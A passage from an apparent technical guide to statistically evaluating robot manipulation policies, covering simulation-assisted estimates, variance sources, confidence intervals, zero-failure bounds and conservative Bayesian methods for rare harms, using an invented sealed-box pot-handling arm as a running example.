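Badithela and colleagues tested the method with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and 60 paired trials at a time. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the uncertainty interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Without simulation, the team would have needed over 25% more real trials for the same precision. The method's guarantee requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same mix as the real ones. Here they came from a separate library, which the team had filtered for similar objects,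 so the guarantee holds only approximately.

The researchers made the simulated scores more useful by using the same random numbers for the policy in both settings and by averaging the results of 20 simulated starts within a 2 cm square around each real starting position. A single simulated rollout would have been a poor guide because the real result can change if the object moves slightly.

Simulation doesn't help when it cannot predict which layouts are hard. Another policy, $\pi_0$, picked up objects from four positions, one of them difficult. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and using simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. When the researchers left out the difficult position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. The simulated results apparently distinguished the difficult position from the easy ones but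 did not predict the smaller differences among the easy ones.

In general, the simulator's error, $Y - f$, must vary less from layout to layout than the real score $Y$ does. In the invented example above, the simulator can therefore be wrong on at most about 20% of layouts. A constant error does no harm, because the correction removes it.

A simulator can therefore rank policies well and still be useless for this purpose. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between real success rates and those from a learned simulator, which generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to. But that correlation was calculated from the averages of six policies, so it doesn't show whether the simulator predicts the result on a particular layout. Another learned simulator, in *DreamFAR* (2026), had a correlation of 0.71 over six combinations of policy and task,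 and it tended to overestimate success. A simulator that matches real results for older policies may also be less accurate for newer ones. *PolaRiS* (2025) notes that SIMPLER, an earlier simulator built for testing policies, no longer tracks real results closely for recent general-purpose policies.

For the sealed box, simulation is most promising for grasping the pot and moving it across the box, where much of the outcome depends on the pot's position. It is least promising at the port, where small differences in contact determine whether the pot slides in or jams. Simulation also cannot support a claim about breaches, because 60 real rollouts would almost certainly contain none, so the team would have no breach data to correct the simulator.

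### A trial plan for the sealed box

All the numbers in this plan are invented. The team has two candidate models and a supply of dummy pots, which are filled with harmless powder and have the same weight, shape and surface as the real ones.

| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | In normal service, the arm places at least 95% of pots in the port within two minutes without breaking a safety rule |
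| Safety rules | The pot doesn't leave the gripper early, tilt by more than 15° or show a dent. Nothing touches a window, and the force on the port's seal stays below 20 newtons |
| Fixed factors | Lamps, cameras, starting pose, command, software and computer |
| Varied factors | Which sockets are full, how much powder each pot holds and how it has settled, powder on the outside, and who loads the tray |
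| Source of layouts | A computer draws them at random from photographs and records of 1,000 trays that the usual technicians loaded with dummy pots |
| Stage 1: choose a model | Both models run on up to 100 shared layouts, in random order, with an operator who doesn't know which is which. A sequential test with a 5% error rate decides when to stop |
| Stage 2: measure it | The chosen model makes one rollout on each of 300 new layouts, drawing new random numbers each time. Good results don't end this stage early |
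| Stage 3: hazardous conditions | The model makes 50 rollouts each with powder on the wrist camera, with a blocked port, and after a stop halfway across the box. The team reports each condition separately |
| Scoring | A force sensor records 1,000 readings a second, and recording continues for five seconds after release. A second person, who didn't run the trials, checks every video |
| Ending a rollout | The pot is in the port, two minutes have passed, or the operator sees danger. A stop for danger counts as unsafe |
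| Halting the trial | Any contact that could have damaged a window or the seal halts the trial, and the result stays in the record |
| Simulation | The team simulates the layouts from stage 1 and compares the results. It uses simulation in stage 2 only if the simulator's error varies less than the real score |
| Records | Layout, measured starting position of the pot, checkpoint, random numbers, room temperature, time of day and reason for stopping |

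The plan needs at most 650 real rollouts. At four minutes each, including the reset, that is about 43 hours, or six working days. Before stage 1, the team should score 50 human demonstrations by the same rules to check that a safe placement is possible.

If the model misses the target in stage 2, the team will probably retrain it on the layouts where it failed. Those 300 layouts then become part of the development set, and the retrained model must be tested on 300 others. The 1,000 recorded trays are enough for one repeat. Technicians would have to load and photograph more trays for a second repeat.

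## Measuring variance and finding its source

The trial plan for the sealed box includes one rollout per layout. Repeating each layout is usually a poor use of time when estimating an average success rate.

### More layouts or more repeats

Suppose a team tests one model on $K$ randomly drawn layouts and makes $J$ rollouts on each. On layout $i$ the model has a true success rate $p_i$, which the team can only estimate. The result of one rollout (1 for success, 0 for failure) has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and averaging $J$ independent rollouts divides that by $J$. The team might also have drawn an unusually easy or hard layout. By the law of total variance these two contributions add up, so the score on a randomly drawn layout has a variance of $\sigma^2 + B/J$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the between-layout variance, meaning the variance of $p_i$ from layout to layout, and $B$ is the average of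 $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is the average trial noise. The final result is the mean of $K$ independent scores, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma^2 + B/J}{K}$$

*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu et al., 2026) derives this formula for robots tested on random scenes. Adding layouts reduces both terms, but repeating each layout reduces only the trial noise, so the variance never falls below $\sigma^2/K$ however many repeats the team runs.

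In an invented case, the arm in the sealed box has a mean success rate of 0.8, a between-layout variance of 0.02 and an average trial noise of 0.14. The table compares three ways to use 100 rollouts. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

| Plan | Variance of the mean | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layouts, 20 repeats each | 0.0054 | ±14 points |
| 10 layouts, 10 repeats each | 0.0034 | ±11 points |
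| 100 layouts, 1 rollout each | 0.0016 | ±8 points |

Even unlimited repeats on five layouts would leave a margin of 12 points. These margins assume the team already knows both variances. If it has to estimate them from five layout scores, it should replace 1.96 with 2.78, which widens the 14-point margin to about 20. A common mistake is to run five layouts 20 times each and use the formula for 100 independent rollouts, which gives a margin of 8 points.

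### What repeats are still needed for

With one rollout per layout, the team cannot tell trial noise from differences between layouts. An arm that succeeds 80% of the time on every layout produces the same kind of data as an arm that always succeeds on 80% of layouts and always fails on the rest. But the team could look for a steadier grip in the first case, while in the second it could find the layouts where the arm fails and keep the arm away from them.

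Repeats separate the two. If $s^2$ is the variance of the measured layout scores and $\hat{p}_i$ is the score on layout $i$, the estimates are

$$\hat{B} = \frac{J}{J-1}\;\text{average of } \hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i), \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = s^2 - \frac{\hat{B}}{J}$$

Suppose the team runs 20 layouts five times each and the scores have a variance of 0.048. If $\hat{B}$ is 0.14, trial noise accounts for 0.14/5 = 0.028 of this, and the remaining 0.02 is the between-layout variance. (The subtraction can give a negative number by chance, in which case the team should report zero.)

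Repeats also make sense when a new layout takes a long time to prepare. If preparing it takes $c_L$ minutes and each rollout takes $c_R$, the most efficient number of repeats is about

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{B}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{c_L}{c_R}}$$

With the invented variances, 12 minutes to prepare each layout and 3 minutes per rollout, this comes to about five rollouts per layout. In ten hours the team could then test 22 layouts five times each, with a margin of 9 points, or 40 layouts once each, with a margin of 12. If preparing a new layout takes no longer than resetting the old one, a single rollout per layout is best. A team that cares about one particular layout, such as a blocked port, has to repeat that one.

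### Confidence intervals for a success rate

The textbook margin for $n$ independent rollouts with a success rate of $\hat{p}$ is $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. It works badly when the rate is close to 0 or 100%. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, reports a policy that succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts, and the textbook interval for this result runs from 84% to 101%. Cowling instead uses the Wilson interval, which gives 80–97%. With $z = 1.96$ it is

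$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This interval is still valid only if the rollouts are independent. If the team repeated layouts, it should first average the results for each layout, then calculate the interval from the spread of those averages.

In *SuperSuit*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained each policy with one seed, tested three checkpoints with 20 real rollouts each and reported the best. For stacking crates, the best checkpoint of their main policy succeeded in 8 of 20 rollouts, with a Wilson interval of 22–61%. Like the Toyota study's uncertainty estimates, this interval applies only to the model tested. The team points out that it doesn't account for variation between seeds or the effect of picking the best checkpoint.

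### Two robots and a random shelf

Gläßer and colleagues applied their formula to an IKEA shelf with twelve compartments. A program chose doors and drawers at random for half of the compartments and left the others empty. In laboratories in two countries, two mobile robots, Hello Robot's Stretch 3 and Boston Dynamics' Spot, tried to open the doors and drawers by at least 10 cm. The study includes 568 trials, but each robot faced only six to eight shelf arrangements per task.

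Spot was better overall. With every shelf arrangement weighted equally, it opened 88% of drawers and 71% of doors, while Stretch opened 64% of drawers and 18% of doors. Small subsets of arrangements could reverse the order. Spot opened 65.0% of drawers in one subset, and Stretch opened 70.7% in another. If one laboratory had tested Spot only on the first subset and another had tested Stretch only on the second, their results would have wrongly ranked Stretch higher.

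The researchers then calculated the smallest true difference that the experiment could reliably detect. They accepted a 10% risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The detectable margin is about 2.49 times the standard error of the difference, or 33 points for doors and 23 for drawers. The observed gaps were 53 and 24 points, so the drawer result barely exceeds its margin. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 45 points, so Spot's advantage there could be trivial or huge. Halving the margins would take about four times as many shelf arrangements.

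Sharing half of the arrangements between the robots reduced the margins to 26 and 18 points. The calculation assumes that an arrangement is equally hard for both robots, which is doubtful for two machines with different reach but more plausible for two checkpoints on the same arm. The same researcher rebuilt the shared arrangements in both laboratories, so the study doesn't show how much results would vary if separate teams rebuilt them.

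### Testing the same model twice

Cowling's study gives the best direct measurement of trial noise on a real arm. A low-cost arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket, with two red balls nearby. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and tested every model on the same ten ball placements, scoring 1,340 episodes over 17 days.

In twelve cases, the same checkpoint was run twice on the ten placements. The two scores differed by 2 out of 10 on average, and the outcome changed between runs in 40 of the 120 comparisons. If every placement had been equally hard, about 44 changes would be expected by chance.

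Those two numbers give a rough estimate of how much placement mattered. Two rollouts at a placement with success rate $p$ disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the share of changed outcomes estimates $2B$. Since 40 is 91% of 44, trial noise made up roughly 91% of the variance and differences between placements about 9%. The between-layout share in the invented case above is 12.5%. But Cowling's data include only 120 pairs of outcomes, so they are compatible with a between-placement share anywhere from zero to about a third. Placement clearly mattered for $\pi_{0.5}$, which succeeded in 17 of 20 episodes at one placement and 6 of 20 at another.

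Running ten episodes per model is almost useless for choosing between two models. Cowling calculates that the scores must differ by about six, such as 2 against 8, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even with 40 episodes per model, the study could not detect differences smaller than about 25 points.

### Differences between training seeds

A difference between two seeds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two tests of the same model. Cowling therefore compared the spread of scores with the spread that independent coin flips would produce. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no more variation than chance. All the models at a given data size learned from the same demonstrations.

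| Policy | Models per data size | Spread between models | Spread between re-tests | Where models differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, a small network trained from scratch | 4 | 1.4 | Not re-tested | One seed was slightly weaker, possibly by chance |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, with part of the network retrained | 3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | No detectable difference |
| SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model | 4 | 1.6 | Not re-tested | Whether the arm started moving |
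| Diffusion Policy, trained from scratch | 2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | Recovery after a missed grasp |

Diffusion Policy shows why re-tests matter. With 100 demonstrations, the first seed scored 6 out of 10 and the second scored 0, then 0 again on a re-test, so that difference was probably real. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed scored 7 and the first scored 3, but the second seed's checkpoint scored 2 when re-tested six days later, so the apparent reversal may not have been real.

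Other studies found small seed effects when they averaged over many attempts. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, the standard deviation across three training seeds was between 0.18 and 1.74 points, depending on the vision network. On real hardware, three seeds of a policy in *PACER* (2026) succeeded in 33, 35 and 32 of 50 attempts each at taking a device apart, a narrower spread than trial noise alone would usually produce.

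A stable average can hide large differences on individual layouts. *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026) trained a policy with five seeds and tested each version from the same ten starting conditions. The averages for the five seeds spanned 1.3 points, and those for the ten starts spanned 19.4. But with twenty seeds and averages over only three starts, the standard deviation was typically about 10 points. A team that retrains its model should therefore not assume that the new one will succeed on the same layouts, even if the overall rate hardly changes.

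### Arms that never started

In 282 of Cowling's 1,340 episodes, the arm never began the task. Both Cowling's arms and the Toyota study's frozen cup-turning robot seem to have learned to stay still from the demonstrations. Cowling's recordings began with a median of 2.8 seconds of idle time before the operator moved.

To test this explanation, Cowling cut the idle period from every demonstration and trained Diffusion Policy again. The arm then failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes, compared with 106 of 110 before the change. Successes rose from 3 of 110 to 49 of 150. Cowling tested the two versions on different days, so the robot or the room might have changed in between. To check for this, Cowling retrained a model on the uncut demonstrations and tested it alongside the new models. It failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes.

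There is strong evidence that trimming the demonstrations helps, but untrimmed demonstrations don't fully explain the freezing. Two other models trained on uncut demonstrations, with a slightly different training setting, failed to start in only 8 of 20 episodes. Diffusion Policy predicts about 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, so at the start of a demonstration it was often trained to predict no movement at all. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds and never froze, which is consistent with this explanation. However, $\pi_{0.5}$ predicts about as far ahead as Diffusion Policy and never froze either.

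The frozen arms also show how an overall success rate can mislead. SmolVLA's success fell from 21 of 40 episodes with 50 demonstrations to 14 of 40 with 100, which makes the extra data look harmful, but the rate hardly changed among episodes in which the arm started (21 of 32 and 14 of 23). Cowling recommends recording how far each attempt gets. For the sealed box, the stages could be starting, gripping the pot, carrying it and seating it in the port.

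### Scoring errors

Scoring mistakes add variation that the robot did not cause. Cowling compared the operator's score sheet with the joint and camera recordings and changed 27 of the 1,340 entries, or 2.0%. Sixteen successes became failures, including four in which the arm had never moved, and six failures became successes. The other five changes were to the type of failure. Ten of the errors came from results entered in the wrong row.

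The operator knew which model was running. The trial plan for the sealed box avoids this in its first stage. The audit could catch only errors that showed up in the recordings, so the true error rate may be higher.

### Differences between software settings and robots

The same checkpoint can score differently under different settings. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026), $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 391 of 400 simulated attempts with the documented command and 365 of 400 with the chunk length stored in the checkpoint's configuration file. Across 64 combinations of settings, the success rate of another model, X-VLA, ranged from 46.7% to 97.5%, while changing the random seed gave a standard deviation of only 0.71 points. A safety case therefore needs to specify the settings as well as the checkpoint.

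Simulated results can vary even when nobody changes anything. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated each of 50 policies three times with the same episodes and random seeds, and each policy's highest and lowest success rates typically differed by 1.39 points. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) re-ran published checkpoints, found gaps of more than 27% on three tasks, and suggests that the simulator may not be deterministic.

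Results can also vary when a policy moves to a second robot, but the evidence is mixed. For *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), someone new to the benchmark built a copy of the test rig at another site. The average success rates of four policies on familiar tasks were within one percentage point of the original results. With only 50 rollouts per policy on the copy, such close agreement was partly luck. The rigs also had closely matched cameras and lamps, and moving the wrist camera by 2 cm lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success at folding a towel from 100% to 40%. In *PACER*, by contrast, the best policy succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts on one hardware setup and 30 of 50 on another. *ArmnetBench v0.1* ran each task on a single robot station, so it provides no evidence on this question. If the sealed-box team installs a second box, it should test that box too.

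### When the training data matter more than the seed

Cowling's comparisons don't show the effect of recording a new set of demonstrations, because all the seeds at a given data size used the same set. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured that effect for a software agent that operates websites. They trained the agent to correct typical mistakes, using three separately collected batches of data and eight training seeds. They measured how often it chose the right action on saved screenshots.

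Retesting the same checkpoint on saved screenshots gave the same result every time, whereas a third of Cowling's ball placements changed outcome when repeated. This is because the screenshots were identical in every test, while the ball's placement on the table varied. The agent was less predictable when it had to complete whole tasks. Two identical tests gave 5 successes out of 5 and then 0 out of 5. This inconsistency ended when Sahu and Pandey stopped the server from reloading the model before each attempt.

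The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. On the hardest task, clicking a filter on a job site, the choice of data batch accounted for 48%. On the two easier tasks, unexplained differences between training runs contributed more than the data did. Results on the hardest task also fell into two groups. About 40% of training runs had success rates near 9% and 60% had rates near 80%, so an average would describe neither group.

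The method is worth copying, but a robot team shouldn't reuse these percentages, since they come from one agent and only three batches of data per task. When Sahu and Pandey took their "different" data from subsets of a single batch, the measured standard deviation was half as large and the worst failures disappeared. If one operator recorded 200 demonstrations over a few days, a team that splits them into four groups of 50 will probably underestimate the variation in the same way. It would need other operators to record new sets.

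### Matching each source to a repetition

To isolate one source of variation, a team repeats the test while changing that source and holding the others as constant as it can. Real rollouts always include trial noise, so each comparison below that uses them also needs some repeats with nothing deliberately changed, for reference.

| Source | What to hold constant | What to repeat or change |
|---|---|---|
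| Trial noise | Checkpoint and layout | Run the same layout again |
| Differences between layouts | Checkpoint | Run many layouts at least twice each |
| Contact and hardware | Recorded motor commands | Replay the commands without the policy |
| The policy's random draws | Saved camera images | Draw many action chunks from the same images |
| Training seed | Demonstrations and layouts | Train with several seeds and test each model twice |
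| Demonstrations | Training method and layouts | Record several new sets and train on each |
| Choice of checkpoint | Training run and layouts | Test several saved copies |
| Changes from day to day | Checkpoint and layouts | Return to the same layouts on other days |
| Software settings | Checkpoint and layouts | Change one setting at a time, then test likely combinations |
| Robot or site | Checkpoint, settings and layouts | Run the same layouts on another robot |
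| Scoring | Recordings | Have a second person score them without seeing the first scores |

### Estimating several sources at once

Testing every source separately takes many rollouts. A logistic mixed-effects model can estimate several from one set of trials. For a rollout on layout $i$ with training seed $s$ on day $d$, a version for the sealed box could be

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta x + u_i + v_s + w_{is} + r_d$$

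The left side is the log-odds of success, which keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 100%. The number $\alpha$ sets the general level, and $x$ is 1 for a dusty pot and 0 for a clean one, so $\beta$ measures the effect of dust. The remaining terms are random effects for the layout's difficulty, the seed's quality, any effect specific to this pairing of seed and layout, and the day. The model treats them as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero. The software estimates a standard deviation for each, and the largest shows which source of variance to investigate first. The model has no separate term for trial noise because it already treats each result as a weighted coin flip.

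The same shift in log-odds has different effects at different success rates. A layout effect of −1 lowers an 80% success rate to about 60%, but a 99% rate only to about 97%. The safety case needs the average rate over all layouts, which differs from the rate on a typical layout. If a typical layout has an 80% success rate and the layout effects have a standard deviation of 1, the average is about 76%, because hard layouts lower the rate more than easy ones raise it.

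*When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) fits a similar model to simulated robot policies, with random effects for the task and for the training seed within each task. It detects an effect of 3.3 points from giving two cameras conflicting information about an object's position, with a 90% interval of 0.6 to 6.3. The study also shows that such a model can miss variation between training batches. When the researchers retrained some of the reference policies in a later batch, success rose by 5.7 points on average and by 32.5 points on one task, so they relied on comparisons within the same batch.

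No statistical model can separate the effects of two factors that always changed together. Cowling tested ACT in brighter light than $\pi_{0.5}$ and on different days, so we cannot tell from the data how much of the gap between them came from the light. The sealed-box team can avoid this problem by running every seed on every layout and spreading each seed's rollouts over several days. For example, five seeds, 40 layouts and two rollouts per combination would require 400 rollouts, or about 27 hours at four minutes each.

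Even five seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds. If seed effects are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and trial noise adds further error. A team that will install one checkpoint and never retrain it can skip the extra seeds and use those rollouts to test more layouts. A team that expects to retrain every few months needs the seed estimate to judge how far the old model's results apply to the new one.

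## What testing can show about rare harm

A team can trace the causes of dropped pots because some pots get dropped in trials. A breach of containment will probably never happen in a trial, so the team needs to know how much it can conclude from not seeing one.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the 300 rollouts in stage 2 of the sealed-box plan end without the arm touching a window. If the true rate of contact is $p$ per rollout and the rollouts are independent, the chance of a clean run of $n$ rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

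$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 rollouts the bound is 0.99%. An arm that makes 5,000 carries a year (an invented figure) could stay under that bound and still touch a window almost 50 times a year.

| Clean rollouts | 95% upper bound | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 hour |
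| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 100,000 hours, or 11 years |

Badithela and colleagues put the usual number of real trials in robotics studies at 20 to 40, which places most studies near the top of this table. A thousand hours is six weeks of continuous work, or twelve weeks if each rollout takes four minutes including the reset.

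The bound means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such trials would record no harm. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, but that chance also depends on what the team knew beforehand.

A single harmful event in 30,000 rollouts raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The team might then extend the trial to 47,400 rollouts, where the formula for one event gives 1 in 10,000 again. But allowing this extension raises the probability of accepting an arm whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 from 5% to about 7.6%. The team should decide before the trial whether to allow an extension and, if it does, require more rollouts.

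### When a clean record proves less

The bound assumes that the rollouts are independent, that the test layouts come from the same mix the arm will meet in service, that the system stays the same and that the team notices every harm. The failure rate depends on the mix of layouts. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that they knew of no way to convert a software test result from one environment to another.

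If the team's instruments detect only a share $d$ of harmful events, the bound weakens to about $3/(nd)$. In an invented example with 300 clean rollouts and instruments that detect 60% of cracks in the port's seal, the bound rises from 1% to 1.7%.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. The software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. They show that even a deliberately cautious reading of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. This is another reason to log the type of every failure at the sealed box.

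Repeated layouts break the assumption of independence. If the team makes $J$ rollouts on each layout, and $r$ is the correlation between rollouts on the same layout, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (J-1)\,r$$

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor for averages of any correlated quantities. The team can divide the number of rollouts by this factor and put the resulting effective number into the zero-failure formula as an approximation. The table shows the results for 300 failure-free rollouts. At $r = 0$ the layout makes no difference, and at $r = 1$ every rollout on a layout ends the same way.

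| Plan | Bound if $r$ = 0.125 | Bound if $r$ = 0.5 | Bound if $r$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 layouts, 1 rollout each | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 60 layouts, 5 rollouts each | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 15 layouts, 20 rollouts each | 3.3% | 10% | 18% |

The value 0.125 is the between-layout share of the variance in the previous section's invented example. It describes ordinary success and failure. The correlation for breaches could be much higher if one odd layout sends the arm into the window every time, and it can't be estimated from a record with no breaches. The safe choice is to count each layout once, as in the last column. That bound holds for any $r$, because repeating a layout can only lower the chance of seeing no breaches in it.

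### Conservative Bayesian inference

The team usually knows more than its trials show. It may know, for example, that the motors are too weak to break the glass at normal speed. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results, but it needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, chosen before testing. Even a careful panel of experts can justify only a few features of the prior. When the trials contain no failures, the estimated failure rate can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody could justify.

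In conservative Bayesian inference, the team states only the claims it can defend about the prior, without inventing the remaining details. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the analyst then updates every prior that fits those claims and reports the worst result. The more the team can specify about the prior, the closer this result comes to that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

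*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives two examples of suitable claims. An assessor might be 80% confident that a robot will never fail catastrophically in a certain unsafe state, or 90% confident that the probability of such a failure is below 0.001.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a claim of the second kind. The developers have a goal $\varepsilon$ for the failure rate and a prior confidence $\theta$ that they have met it. They also name a floor below which the rate cannot lie, because of hardware faults for instance, though the floor drops out of the formula when no failures occur. After $n$ clean trials, the lowest confidence that the rate is below some less demanding limit $p$ is

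$$C = \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p)^n}$$

This is the worst case because it puts the hopeful share $\theta$ at the highest rate the claim allows and the doubtful share just above $p$, where the arm isn't good enough but is most likely to pass the trials anyway. Each clean trial shifts a little probability from the doubtful share to the hopeful one.

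Suppose the sealed-box team aims for 1 window contact in 100,000 carries and wants to claim fewer than 1 in 10,000 (both invented).

| Prior confidence in the goal | Confidence in the claim after 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 50.7% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 90.2% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 95.1% | 0 |

Three hundred trials barely change the answer, so it depends almost entirely on the prior. In the last row, the team could make its claim from the prior alone, without running any trials. No number of clean trials can support a claim that the rate is below the goal, because the stated belief allows the true rate to equal the goal.

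A strong prior therefore needs strong evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified to a similar standard, later proved free of safety faults. They also suggest relying on simple protective subsystems that contain no machine learning, since engineers can verify those by established methods. A separate monitor on the arm could be such a subsystem in the sealed box.

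A short series of trials lowers the limit on the average contact rate more than it raises confidence in a claim about that rate. An assessor might be 95% sure that the contact rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and unable to say anything about the other 5%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from a simple case like this, in which an expert is not certain of a claim. In the worst case, the other 5% is the chance that the arm hits the window every time, so the average rate could be about 5%. After 300 clean trials, a formula that Zhao and colleagues quote from earlier work limits the average to about 1.6 in 10,000. The limit falls because the clean trials make a very high contact rate very unlikely, although they can't distinguish a low rate from an even lower one.

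The two calculations have different worst-case priors. The average is worst when the doubtful share is placed at a rate of about 1 in 290. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst-case prior for one quantity to calculate another gives answers that are too optimistic.

Their method also covers a system that has changed. In their example, developers who start with 90% confidence that a self-driving car meets its goal need 69 million miles without a death to support a certain claim. If they are sure that a new version is no less safe, the claim applies to it without further driving. If they are 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed when starting afresh because believing that a version is probably no worse than the last is weaker than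 being 90% confident that it meets a stated goal. After retraining its policy, the sealed-box team should therefore check whether it can again justify confidence in the original goal, instead of relying on the old version's record.

The formulas still assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, with weak prior evidence, more failure-free trials can even lower a cautious assessor's confidence. If trials tend to repeat the previous result, even an arm that isn't good enough is likely to produce a long series without failures.

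### Can testing ever show a very low rate?

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this requirement by pointing out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

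Removing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system that its engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Mostly rare faults remain because the frequent ones show up early. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

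These arguments are right about one-in-a-billion rates, but many robots don't need rates that low. Butler and Finelli themselves make an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. The sealed box is a mild example. If it handles 20 pots a day (an invented figure), 30,000 carries would take about four years in service but only six weeks of non-stop testing.

Prior evidence can also reduce the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical bound requires 275 million death-free miles. Zhao and colleagues need only 69 million if they start with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer, but 476 million if they start with 10%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but they don't think it helps enough to show ultra-high reliability.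 This may be because most of the support for such a claim would have to come from the prior, as in the table for the sealed box.

A more promising reply for the sealed box is to test each step towards a breach. The expert panel's invented estimates were 1 in 1,000 for leaving the path, 1 in 20 for then hitting a window and 1 in 50 for the window cracking. Showing the combined rate of one in a million directly would take three million clean carries. Showing each step separately would take about 4,100 carries, 80 departures from the path and 203 impacts, all without the bad outcome. (These numbers give each step a third of the permitted 5% error, so the three bounds hold together with 95% confidence.)

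The team has to stage the departures and the impacts, but the staged ones may be gentler than real ones. Butler and Finelli raise a related objection to how engineers assess backup software. Engineers like to multiply the failure rates of separately written programs as if the programs failed independently, but no practical experiment can confirm independence at very low failure rates. The chain of steps avoids assuming independence only if the tests of each step start in the conditions that the previous step would really produce.

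### Searching for failures

A team can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to happen. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail. An AI model picks points on the object's surface, and software moves them to bend the shape slightly. The software runs the policy on many such shapes in simulation, keeps the ones that cause the most failures, alters them again and repeats the process. When Goel and colleagues tried shapes from the search on a real arm, success fell from 90% to as little as 22.5%. In one case, a slightly altered USB plug twisted in the gripper as it touched the socket. Further training on an altered shape raised success on that shape back to as much as 90%.

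Testers can also search for harm directly. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a hazardous or fragile object in simulated scenes and moved it up to ten times towards the places where the gripper passed or closed. The six models they tested then behaved unsafely in a large share of episodes, from 64.9% for OpenVLA, an older model that often fails ordinary tasks, to 95.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$.

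Neither study gives a failure rate for ordinary use, because the search selects conditions that cause failure. Nobody knows how often a supplier delivers a plug with that bend. A search that finds nothing doesn't give a bound on that rate either. If the team tries 1,000 layouts chosen by the search without a breach, it can't put $n = 1{,}000$ into the zero-failure formula, because the layouts weren't sampled at random from service.

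### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also favours dangerous conditions, but it corrects for doing so. If condition $s$ has probability $P(s)$ in service and $q(s)$ in the trials, each failure counts with a weight of $P(s)/q(s)$:

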